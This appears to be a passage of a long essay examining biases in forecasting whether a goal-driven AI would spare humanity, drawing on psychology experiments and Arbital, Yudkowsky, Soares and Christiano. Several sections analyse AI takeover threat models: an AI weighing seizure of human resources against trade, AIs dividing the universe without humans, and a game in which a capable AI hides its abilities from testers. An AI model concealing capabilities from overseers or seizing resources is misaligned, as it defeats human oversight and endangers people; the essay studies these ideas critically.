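A person can search for a long time and still look in the wrong places. Dawson and colleagues studied this with a reasoning puzzle called the Wason selection task. In the original version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The right choices are E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 20% of people solve it. Most choose E, but many leave out the 7.

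In their first study, Dawson and colleagues gave 44 students at Cornell University a questionnaire that classified them as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each student then tested a supposed scientific hypothesis that everyone with high lability, or everyone with low lability, in a certain group had died early. When the hypothesis implied an early death for people like them, 46% of students chose the right cards, compared with 10% when it concerned the other type.

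In the second study, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers". The success rate was 52% for negative stereotypes about the student's own group and 16% for all the others combined. Familiarity does not explain the difference, since students testing a *positive* stereotype about their own group succeeded only 14% of the time.

These studies are good evidence for the "must I believe this?" half of Gilovich's distinction, but weaker evidence for the other half. Students did about as badly with a flattering claim as with an insulting claim about somebody else, and about as badly as people usually do with neutral letters and numbers. People normally don't seem to look for the refuting card. A threat made them look for it, but there is no sign that a welcome claim made them look less than usual, although so few people solved the puzzle anyway that a further drop would have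 been hard to detect.

Trying harder may not be enough either, as Dawson and colleagues note that offering money for the right answer does little to improve performance on the task. Wanting a particular rule to be false helped because it led people to look for the case that could disprove it. A predictor who sincerely wants to be accurate might likewise examine a pleasing policy at length and never look for an alternative.

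Outside the laboratory, people may not always test unwelcome claims better than welcome ones. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* used a variant of the task just before and just after the 2012 US presidential election, with claims such as "the incumbent always wins when unemployment drops". How people reasoned depended on a combination of their ideology, which candidate the claim favoured, and whether the vote had already happened.

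Giving an answer can also bias the search that follows, even if the person had no reason to want that answer. In a visual task in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people gathered more information about the option they had already chosen, especially if they were confident. They then tended to keep their choice even when it was wrong. The bias disappeared when the experimenters controlled what people saw. Someone who has publicly predicted that an AI will keep humans as trading partners may have the same bias, whatever they originally hoped.

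### From evidence to policies

People predicting a paperclip maximiser's behaviour tend to stop searching once they think "this would help the objective". This is an extremely low standard for satisficing. Trading with humans meets it because trade would produce some paperclips, but so would nearly any other policy that leaves a factory running. Like "can I believe this?", it is a test that people can almost always pass. Anyone who applied it consistently would have to accept unpleasant policies just as readily. Giving everyone heroin would help an AI maximise smiles, but few people would conclude from this alone that the AI will do it.

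The experiments support two parts of this account. People often stop at an adequate answer even when further information is free, and they stop sooner when the answer is one they want. None of the experiments asked participants to predict a non-human optimiser, so applying the findings to AI is an inference. Participants in the factory and ball-drawing experiments also chose between two known answers and decided how much evidence to collect, whereas a predictor has to invent the possible answers. The predictor may stop because no more come to mind, which looks the same to an observer as stopping on purpose.

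The effect could also differ in size. Participants had a small sum of money at stake and could expect a definite right answer, whereas people forecasting what a future AI will do are hoping for the survival of humanity, and their forecasts may go unchecked for years. Both differences might make a pleasing answer more tempting. But people who take the subject seriously may also be more careful than a student earning an extra €1.25, and the experiments cannot show which influence is greater.

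A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe an AI with a simple objective and randomly give each participant either a pleasant or an unpleasant candidate policy, with the two matched for how well they serve the objective and how ordinary they seem. Participants would then list as many alternatives as they wished before predicting what the AI would do, with a prize for finding the highest-scoring policy. If they were only satisficing, the two groups would list about the same number. If they stopped because they liked the answer, those given the pleasant policy would list fewer. A third group given no starting policy would show whether the pleasant one shortened the search or the unpleasant one lengthened it, which the card experiments leave unclear.

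## Why a useful strategy may not be the best one

Arbital uses the example of buying a plane ticket to distinguish two claims that people easily confuse, that a policy helps and that no other policy would help more. Suppose you want to get to San Francisco and someone offers you a ticket for $20,000. Buying it would be better than staying at home. But if someone else sells a ticket for $400, nobody who knew your plans would expect you to buy the expensive one.

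Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of doing nothing. An argument for a pleasing policy $\pi_1$ usually shows that

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0]$$

whereas a prediction that the optimiser will choose $\pi_1$ needs

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

Showing that a policy beats doing nothing takes one comparison, but showing that it is the best requires comparing it with every other policy. Refuting the prediction that an optimiser will choose it is easier, because a critic only has to name one rival policy, $\pi_2$, that scores higher. The critic does not have to show that the optimiser will choose $\pi_2$, and usually can't, since some third policy may beat both.

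Nobody can check every policy one by one, but a very general claim can sometimes be justified without doing so. Arbital's example is "acquire resources". It is hard to imagine that the best policy for most objectives would involve acquiring none. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is much narrower, and there is probably a better way to get resources. Pleasing policies tend to be similarly narrow. For example, "Trade with the people now alive, under their existing property laws" specifies the partners, the method and the rules.

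A policy can also be useful for a long time and then stop being useful. In an example from Arbital, a chess program picks whichever move gives it the best chance of checkmate. That usually means keeping its pawns, but it sacrifices one when doing so gives it a better chance. Someone who watches it guard its pawns wrongly concludes that it must have a drive to protect them, or it would never have got so far in the game. An AI that trades with people because trade produces paperclips would likewise stop once something else produced more. A policy is a complete course of action, so "trade with humans until they are no longer needed" is a rival to "trade with humans", though for a while an observer could not tell the two apart.

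### The lower-bound test

A forecaster who cannot find the best policy can still put a floor under its score. For any rival $\pi_2$ that anyone can think of,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi^{*}] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_2]$$

because the optimiser could always have chosen $\pi_2$. Arbital supposes that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, if nobody opposed it at the start, could make $10^{55}$ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached. It should then end up with at least that many, whatever it actually does. Anyone who predicts a gentler policy has to explain how it would yield more than $10^{55}$. Arbital cannot see how a paperclip maximiser could do this by trading with humans and obeying property law, so it rejects the idea that most objectives lead to obeying property law, at least until someone describes a version that does better.

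Trade confined to this planet would fall far short of the floor, since the whole mass of the Earth would make only about $6 \times 10^{27}$ one-gram paperclips. Taking the rest of the reachable universe and leaving the Earth alone would miss the floor by only a minute fraction. That policy still fails the test for an AI that values only paperclips, though a very small extra consideration could reverse the result.

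The test depends on the estimate for $\pi_2$ and on the condition that nobody opposes the AI. If humans could stop it, converting everything would score $10^{55}$ times its chance of success, and cooperating for longer might have a better chance. A forecaster can also overrate the unpleasant policy by ignoring its practical difficulties while listing every difficulty of the pleasant one. The comparison is fair only if both estimates assume the same AI, with the same abilities and opponents.

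### How often a pleasing policy would win

A toy model shows how much it matters whether policies that please humans also tend to serve the objective. Suppose an optimiser has 1,000 policies to choose from, and 10 of them please humans. Each policy's score is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, regardless of whether humans like it. The 10 pleasing policies have a 1% chance of including the best one, the same as the short list of 10 described earlier.

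The highest of $n$ such scores is $n/(n+1)$ on average. The best pleasing policy therefore scores 10/11 on average, or about 0.909, and the best of the others scores 990/991, or about 0.999. A forecaster who found a policy scoring 0.909 could correctly report that it achieves nine-tenths of the maximum, but on average 90 other policies would still beat it.

Now add 0.01 to the score of every pleasing policy. The chance that the best policy is pleasing becomes

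$$P \approx (1 - 0.99^{10}) + 0.009 \approx 0.105$$

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one pleasing policy started above 0.99. With the bonus it scores more than 1, which no rival can reach. The 0.009 covers the cases in which a pleasing policy wins without getting past 1. Other bonuses give these results:

| Added to every pleasing score | Chance that the best policy is pleasing |
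|---|---|
| −0.01 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 41% |
| 0.10 | 66% |

When scores crowd together near the top, even a small positive or negative correlation between pleasing humans and serving the objective greatly changes the chance that the best policy pleases humans, because a bonus of 0.01 lifts a policy above most of its competitors. Paperclip totals need not crowd together, since one policy might produce a million times as many as another. Suppose instead that the number of policies reaching a given score halves each time the score doubles. Raising every pleasing policy's score by 1% then leaves the chance at about 1%, and pleasing policies would need roughly a hundredfold advantage to reach even odds.

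The correlation has to be estimated from facts about the optimiser and its situation, because the model does not determine it. For a paperclip maximiser that can do without people, the correlation is probably negative, since any policy people like uses some matter and energy for something other than making paperclips. For an AI that needs people to run its power stations, it could be strongly positive, because policies that people hate would tend to fail.

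### The trade argument

Comparative advantage is a real and surprising result, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two invented countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia gains from the swap even though it is better at making both things.

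In both scenarios, Sylvania keeps its land, its workers and its freedom to refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out this assumption. Each side trades only if it does at least as well as it would alone, but this holds only if it can choose to be left alone. A dictator of England who had conquered Portugal would still want an efficient division of labour between wine and cloth, but the dictator would decide what the Portuguese got out of it.

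One of Yudkowsky's examples is that Ricardo's law does not guarantee that horses will escape the glue factory once people have cars. The reply also objects that the law never applied to horses, because they could not opt out of working for their owners. Either way, the law does not protect humans from an AI that can take what it wants.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a numerical example of the missing comparison. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one.

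The post adds that if the person could make 100 videos a day and the world lasted only one day, the AI would attempt a takeover even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. On the post's figures, the break-even point seems nearer one in 1,000, because a day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while the person's energy would be enough for 50,000. This assumes that the AI loses only the trade if the takeover fails.

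Putting the cost of seizure into the comparison gives a simple rule. Suppose trade with humans yields 10 paperclips, and the humans' resources would yield 1,000 if the AI seized them. Let $k$ be what the seizure costs the AI in effort, damage and risk, measured in paperclips. Trade wins only if

$$10 > 1{,}000 - k, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k > 990$$

If $k$ is 500, trade still beats doing nothing by 10 paperclips, but it loses to seizure by 490. Comparative advantage explains the gain of 10, but it has no bearing on the 1,000 or on $k$, which determine whether seizure is better than trade.

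Even an AI that respected property might not buy enough from humans to keep them alive. Yudkowsky compares selling to a superintelligence with trying to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault for a cookie. Arnault would have to want the cookie and have no cheaper source. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory of comparative advantage leaves open how the two parties divide the gains. Yudkowsky adds that the usual arithmetic assumes that the workers survive, but it is not always profitable to feed a horse enough hay to keep it alive. Humans who owned land or shares could live on those, but the argument would then depend on the AI respecting their ownership rather than on the value of their work.

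### The argument from varied experience

The argument that a paperclip maximiser would keep humans as advisers has some merit. An AI that does not yet know what information it will need has a reason to preserve its sources, since it may not be able to restore one it has destroyed.

The rival policy in Arbital is for the AI to take human brains apart, archive their contents, and then simulate a far larger variety of agents and circumstances. The archive would preserve much of what made humans worth keeping. The simulations would be more useful than living humans because the AI could choose agents and circumstances for their relevance to paperclips, whereas eight billion people living as they please spend very little time on anything relevant to paperclips.

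This rival strategy requires an AI that can read a brain accurately and run simulations efficiently. Yudkowsky puts a human body's power use at about 100 watts, so an AI whose simulations needed far more than that might keep the original people for some time. It would still have no reason to keep more people than it found informative, or to let them live as they chose. If it wants variety of experience, it could get more by assigning people unusual lives than by letting them choose their own, since the lives people choose are often similar.

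### Whether humans are ever the most efficient solution

Yudkowsky and Soares generalise from cases like these in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They claim that happy, healthy and free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, whether the goal is paperclips, art, beauty or truth.

They test it on the AI that loves symmetry, and grant that its idea of symmetry is so peculiar that only a human body satisfies it. The people now alive are still not the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones. It could also fit in more people by storing them compactly than by letting them wander about. The forecast that people will flourish is right only if humans are the best material, the people now alive are the best examples, and freedom is the most efficient way of keeping them.

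Farm animals show how the later conditions can fail even when the first one holds. Chickens are the most efficient way humanity has to get eggs, yet farmers have bred them to lay faster and kept them in dreadful conditions. Some chickens bred for meat now grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. People who care about chickens push for better treatment, but that concern is separate from wanting cheap eggs. Chicken farming may not last either, since several start-ups are trying to make meat without animals. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects a capable enough AI to replace people in the same way, taking them apart once it can turn their atoms into better trading partners.

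Yudkowsky and Soares generalise this claim from examples and do not prove it. It is most convincing for an AI that can rearrange matter almost at will, because such an AI has a huge range of alternatives to relying on people. It is less convincing for an AI limited to today's factories, because that AI could not replace most of what people do. The claim also applies only to objectives that do not mention human welfare, and everyone in the dispute agrees that an AI that cared about people in the right way would be an exception.

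### Costly conflict

In the trade example, the pleasing policy is best for the optimiser if seizure is expensive enough, and some people think it usually would be. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that many social scientists regard war as costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade between rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate. The parties need not like each other or want the same things. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, therefore expects AIs with their own objectives to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and buy what they want within existing institutions.

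*Comparative advantage and AI* offers a related reason for hope, which is that humans can make agreements. Mosquitoes cannot make or keep them, and the writer thinks this does more than the difference in power to explain why people do not trade with mosquitoes. The reply is that people might exterminate mosquitoes even if they could trade with them, and that humans may be too slow to coordinate with a superintelligence.

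Bargaining does help in one respect, because the two sides can agree on something between a small trade and a complete seizure. The threshold of 990 applies when those are the AI's only choices. With $k$ at 200, seizure would leave the AI with 800 paperclips, so both sides would prefer a deal that gave it resources worth 900 and left the humans with the remaining 100. In general, humans can hope to keep resources worth up to $k$, so their share will be small if $k$ is small.

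*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that could almost certainly take over but would rather not risk failing. It asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves humans the rest. If it cares only about its expected share, and gets nothing if it fights and loses, the deal is better for it than fighting when its chance of losing is above 0.1%. Humans would survive under this policy, but most people have a much more pleasing one in mind.

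A high cost of fighting does not guarantee peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which humans either trust the AI or act against it first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Let $\Delta$ be the value to the AI of confrontation minus the value of avoiding it:

$$\Delta = V_{\text{conf}} - V_{\text{no-conf}}$$

If $\Delta$ is zero or more, the only equilibrium is conflict. If $\Delta$ is negative, the AI's best response to trust is to cooperate. But that leaves two stable outcomes, peace and mutual attack, because each side may attack if it expects the other to.

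Standard theories of war also explain why parties sometimes fight when a deal would suit both of them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that two of these causes, poor information and the inability to make binding promises, are especially likely between humans and AI, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A game in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) shows how the information might stay hidden. Humans in this game would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable, since they can't tell which capable AIs are safe. An AI that reveals its abilities therefore gets nothing. One that hides them gets

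$$(1 - \eta)V - \zeta$$

where $V$ is what it gains from continuing to operate, $\eta$ is the chance that testing exposes it, and $\zeta$ is the cost of hiding. If this is positive, a capable AI hides. Even an AI that cares about humans hides in this model, because it also values the good it expects to do.

Promises are difficult because $k$, the amount an AI would lose by attempting seizure, can change. A deal may suit the AI when $k$ is 990, but if it uses its share to build factories and defences, $k$ may fall to only 50 a few years later. Humans who foresee this may not trust the deal in the first place.

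There is also no puzzle if the AI would lose little by fighting. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls a conflict costly when some other outcome would have been better for all the parties, and separately notes that a conflict costly for humans might not be costly for the AI. The theory that rational parties avoid wasteful wars predicts peace only where war would be wasteful for both.

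### Limited power

An AI with limited power may have little use for what it could take. The trade example assumed that the AI could make 1,000 paperclips from the humans' resources. If it can't run the mines and power stations without people, it might make only 5. Trading for 10 would then be better even if seizure were effortless and risk-free. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* explains in much the same way why countries seldom invade their trading partners: most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which a conqueror would need a lot of time to rebuild and take over.

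The most realistic case for a pleasing policy in the short run is that the AI still depends on people. The same AI might later behave badly without any change in its objective, because its own progress removes this reason to cooperate. Arbital assumes that the paperclip maximiser is unopposed, so the $10^{55}$ floor holds only for an AI that no longer depends on people.

A weaker AI is not always safer. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if AIs do seize power, less powerful ones are likely to kill a larger fraction of people, because it would be harder for them to be sure of winning without those deaths. A weak AI might therefore be less likely to choose to seize power, but more violent if it did.

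### Rival agents

If several AIs compete, each may want rules against seizure because it could become a victim. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the most hopeful version of this argument, proposing that AIs be given legal personhood and inalienable ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need. AIs would then support the legal order because it protected them from each other as well as from humans. An AI that broke a treaty with humans might also frighten its other partners, which would raise $k$.

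Humans would benefit from the AIs' rules only if those rules included them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that several AIs could agree to divide the universe and the proceeds of dismantling the biosphere, and leave humans out of the negotiations. Another commenter replies that coordination is difficult for AIs too, and that it is unclear why they would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. Human allies would also be more useful during a close contest between AIs than after one AI had won.

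Competition can also put generous AIs at a disadvantage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* compares AIs that give part of their resources to humans with AIs that keep everything but risk a sanction. An AI that gives away a tenth of its resources falls behind one that gives nothing, unless the expected sanction takes at least a tenth of the selfish AI's resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner hardly changes how much the AIs can obtain in total, but it could determine which of them gets it.

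### An AI that cares slightly about humans

A pleasing policy can also win if the objective gives some weight to humans, and even a small weight may be enough. When Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity, Christiano replied in the comments that people should estimate how much the AI would gain by doing so. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thought the main loss from sparing humans would be a delay, closer to a month than a year, while the AI kept the Earth habitable.

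A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would pay much more than that to preserve the environment, to avoid killing strangers, or even to respect gods they don't believe in. Preferences seem to form messily, so he sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would have no concern at all for the civilisation that created it. With so few resources at stake, even a slight preference for or against human survival could matter more than the resources. He put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at around 50%, and thought Soares's post explained poorly why it would be that high and not nearer 1%.

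Soares answered that his post was about an AI that truly doesn't care, and that he had deliberately left the case of an AI that cares slightly for discussion elsewhere. He expected that making an AI care even a tiny amount, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, would be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but he suspected that it would then build an improved imitation of humanity, which he did not count as survival.

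A formula from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* makes it easier to see what Christiano's argument needs. An AI has resources $r$ and gives $x$ of them to humans. With no other AIs involved, its payoff is

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\kappa\,(r - x) + \alpha\, u_H(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is its weight on humans, $\kappa$ is the value it puts on each unit it keeps, and $u_H(x)$ is how well off $x$ makes the humans. The AI gives them something if

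$$\alpha\, u_H'(0) > (1 - \alpha)\,\kappa$$

Here $u_H'(0)$ is the benefit to humans per unit when they have nothing. If $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $\kappa$ is 1, that benefit must exceed 999. This is demanding for most gifts, but the resources that keep eight billion people alive might well meet the condition. If the AI cares about humans only as one more use of matter, with no special value on the first small share, it may give them nothing.

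A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrated the same objection with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, preserving the Earth might mean giving up a whole galaxy that the AI could use for something else. The post's author replied that slight caring meant a willingness to make these small sacrifices, which is different from slightly preferring humans to nothing. That answers the objection to the arithmetic, but it makes the likelihood of slight caring harder to judge, because evidence that an AI likes humans a little is not yet evidence that it would give up a galaxy for them.

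In a later reply about what an AI would care about, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for the sake of argument that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Even then, it might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Its other preferences could also interfere with this one, just as human conservationists might remove the most painful parasites from nature if they could.

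This in effect applies the comparison between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ to the part of the objective that concerns humans. An AI with a slight concern for people could serve it by leaving them alone, but something stranger might serve it better. How much this matters depends on the kind of concern. An AI that wanted creatures like humans to exist would have many alternatives to keeping the existing population, but one that wanted to avoid harming the people already alive would have few.

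The remaining disagreement is about how AI systems acquire preferences, which no argument about efficiency can settle. The Redwood Research post puts the chance of at least a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%, counting both the AI's own preferences and payments from other civilisations that might value human survival. Allowing for AIs that are impatient, make mistakes or are racing each other, it estimates a 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover and an expected death toll of about half of all people. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

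## Arguing that another objective supports one's own preference

People who have settled on a pleasing policy usually defend it by appealing to the optimiser's objective. Yudkowsky calls an objective a fake optimisation criterion when people cite it to support a choice it would not select. In the post of that name on Read the Sequences, he imagines someone who says everyone should have a laptop, and who spends $1 million on a gem-studded laptop for themselves. The same money would have bought 5,000 of the cheap laptops that the non-profit One Laptop Per Child made for children in poor countries.

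In Yudkowsky's *Fake Justification* (2007), the buyer defends the purchase by pointing out that it gives work to the laptop maker and its advertising agency, whose staff will buy meals and haircuts. The buyer adds that the growing economy will eventually let many people buy laptops of their own. Each step might be true, but ordering 5,000 cheap laptops would also give people work, and 5,000 people would get a laptop straight away.

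Yudkowsky calls this fake justification, because the buyer's stated reasons did not produce the choice and could not have changed it. The buyer thought "Ooh, shiny", bought the laptop, and came up with the economics afterwards. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as motivated stopping, because that would imply that the buyer had searched. He says the same of people who have stopped believing in Christianity but say they revere the Bible as literature. To reach that view honestly, they would have had to read many candidates neutrally and find the Bible the best. He allows that fame is a reasonable way to choose candidates, so the Bible could have been on the list with Shakespeare, but he doubts that anyone did the reading.

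Both posts test a choice by whether someone who began with only the objective would have arrived at it. Someone with $1 million who wanted to provide laptops would not have bought one covered in gems. Similarly, if the objective were only to increase the number of paperclips, they would probably not have chosen a world of eight billion free people trading under their existing property laws.

### Why a late justification is weak evidence

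A buyer might admit that their original reason was bad, but insist that they have since looked for the best way to provide laptops and found nothing better than the purchase they had already made. Yudkowsky replies that this would be an amazing coincidence. If rolling dice would probably not have picked the best option, an unrelated impulse probably didn't either.

The coincidence is easier to judge with numbers. Let $p$ be the chance, before any checking, that the preferred option really is the best one. Let $q$ be the chance that the person would still endorse it after checking if it were not the best. If they would always endorse it when it was the best, then

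$$P(\text{best} \mid \text{endorsed}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

With $p$ at 1%, the results are:

| Chance of endorsing a wrong choice ($q$) | Chance that an endorsed choice is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

However long a check takes, it supports a conclusion only if it had a real chance of overturning it. Yudkowsky accepts that such checks count, but he thinks people greatly overestimate how likely they are to change their minds. He compares most dutiful self-criticism to elections in a one-party state.

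The argument is weaker when $p$ is not small. An employee who wants a raise may be badly underpaid and about to leave, in which case the raise could well be the company's best use of the money. The test gives a reason for suspicion, which is stronger when the preference and the objective are less related.

### Why people might argue this way

Yudkowsky attributes this tendency to humans having evolved in groups where arguments affected who prospered and who died. In his example on Read the Sequences, someone wants a hated rival, Uglak, executed. Saying "I hate him" would persuade few people, so they argue that the good of the tribe requires it. Uglak has to argue that the tribe's moral code requires his survival. Today's humans are descended from the people who won such disputes, and Yudkowsky thinks they inherited a knack for showing that almost any standard supports what they already want.

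He adds that people argue more persuasively for what they believe. Selection would then have favoured people who sincerely came to believe that the tribe's interests matched their own. This idea comes from the biologist Robert Trivers, who, according to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (Von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) lists three advantages for people who believe their own falsehoods: they don't show the signs of conscious lying, they avoid the mental effort of lying, and others may punish them less if the falsehood comes out.

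A knack for arguing that one's own preference serves another objective would be useful to the employee in Arbital's example, who argues that a raise would be good for the company. The boss decides based on beliefs about what helps the company, and the employee can change those beliefs by supplying a fact the boss didn't know or by making the raise sound better than it is. The boss is also busy and may not compare the raise with every other use of the money, so showing that the raise would help the company may be enough.

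Such arguments have no effect on natural selection, because a gene variant spreads or disappears according to how many copies its carriers leave. A paperclip maximiser might understand such an argument and learn a useful fact from it, but it would change its plans only if that fact changed which policy it expected to produce the most paperclips. It would also keep looking for a better policy, so the speaker could not benefit from it ending its search early.

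People who argue about what an AI would do are addressing other people, who can be as persuadable as the boss. An argument that would have no effect on a paperclip maximiser can still persuade readers and earn its author credit. If people evolved to believe their own persuasive arguments, the AI's absence from the audience would do little to stop them.

### Bargaining over the same facts

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed a series of experiments on how people's interests affect what they consider fair. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a dispute over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages about the case. They then guessed, with a reward for accuracy, how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same material, and said what settlement they thought was fair. They had 30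 minutes to reach a deal, and each side lost $5,000 of the game's money for every five minutes without one.

The guess about the judge's award is especially relevant to predicting an optimiser. The judge had already decided, by a standard unrelated to either player's interests, so a slanted guess could not influence the award. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses were still almost twice as high as defendants' on average.

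In the 1995 version, which Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some participants learned their role before reading the case and others only after reading it and making their guesses. According to figures collected by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) in *Self-Persuasion*, learning the role first widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about $25,500 and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement by about $26,000. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how people read the evidence.

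Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment and found smaller effects in the same direction. The standardised effects on the two gaps averaged about half the original size. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but this effect was so much weaker that a Bayesian analysis put most of the weight on no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful.

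A simpler study, described by Babcock and colleagues, shows how fairness can support two convenient answers. Messick and Sentis told participants that one person had been paid $25 for seven hours' work, and asked what someone who had worked ten hours should get. Participants said $35.24 on average if they had worked longer themselves, and $30.29 if the other person had. People can sincerely call either figure fair, since the first nearly matches the same hourly rate, which would give $35.71, and the second moves towards equal total pay.

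Babcock and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Among 49 pairs of business students, some had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they guessed and negotiated. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 in those pairs and $21,783 in the others. Only 4% of the pairs who listed weaknesses failed to reach a deal, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

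### Persuaders who persuade themselves

The bargaining experiments gave people a stake in the outcome, but Trivers's theory is about persuading others. *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) tested it with 306 people online, who wrote about a fictional man called Mark and earned a bonus if their writing was persuasive. Some had to present him as likeable, some as unlikeable, and the rest could give their honest impression. Before writing, they watched short videos of him and could stop whenever they liked. For some participants, the early videos showed him recycling or returning a wallet, and later ones showed him catcalling or punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

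Scientific American reports that people who had to make Mark seem likeable stopped watching sooner if his good behaviour came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing. This matches the whole sequence Trivers proposed. However, the researchers assigned the goals but not the beliefs, so participants who convinced themselves might have written better essays for another reason, such as trying harder.

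Schwardmann and van der Weele studied this problem in experiments with 688 people (*Deception and Self-Deception*, 2019). Participants took an intelligence test and bet money on how well they had done. Those who knew they could later earn money by persuading others that they had done well were about six percentage points more confident. The researchers also manipulated confidence directly and found that greater confidence made people more persuasive (*Persuasion and self-persuasion*, Imperfect Cognitions, 2020).

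But sincerity may help less than the theory needs it to. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), 100 students each recorded a 30-second video describing a real news story and another describing one they had made up. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. Viewers believed 56% of the true ones and 52% of the false ones. If liars do almost as well as honest people, there is little to gain from believing your own lies. However, the viewers were strangers watching short clips. Members of a small tribe would have known one another for years and might have been much better at spotting a lie.

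Competitive debating provides a test outside the laboratory because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and then answered questions for money just before they spoke. In one debate, about whether to regret freedom of movement in the European Union, one question was whether more than 35% of people polled in the UK thought Europe's border-free area did their country more harm than good.

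Debaters on the proposing side rated facts that favoured it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters on the other side did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the proposing side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't change either gap much, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts as less experienced ones, but just as much in their confidence. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies.

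In Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. More than half of those assigned to argue for the petitioner predicted a win for the petitioner, compared with fewer than 20% of those arguing for the other side. The share among students who played judges was in between. The bias appeared within 40 minutes, and reminding students to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

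Nobody in these two studies chose their side, so the bias did not require an existing preference. People who forecast that AI will spare humanity usually have a strong preference, which could make the effect larger. But a shift of 6 or 7 points would change the answer only if the question was already close. Yudkowsky's claim that people can argue from practically any goal to practically any action is much stronger, and none of these experiments asked participants to defend one action using many different goals.

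### Other explanations of motivated reasoning

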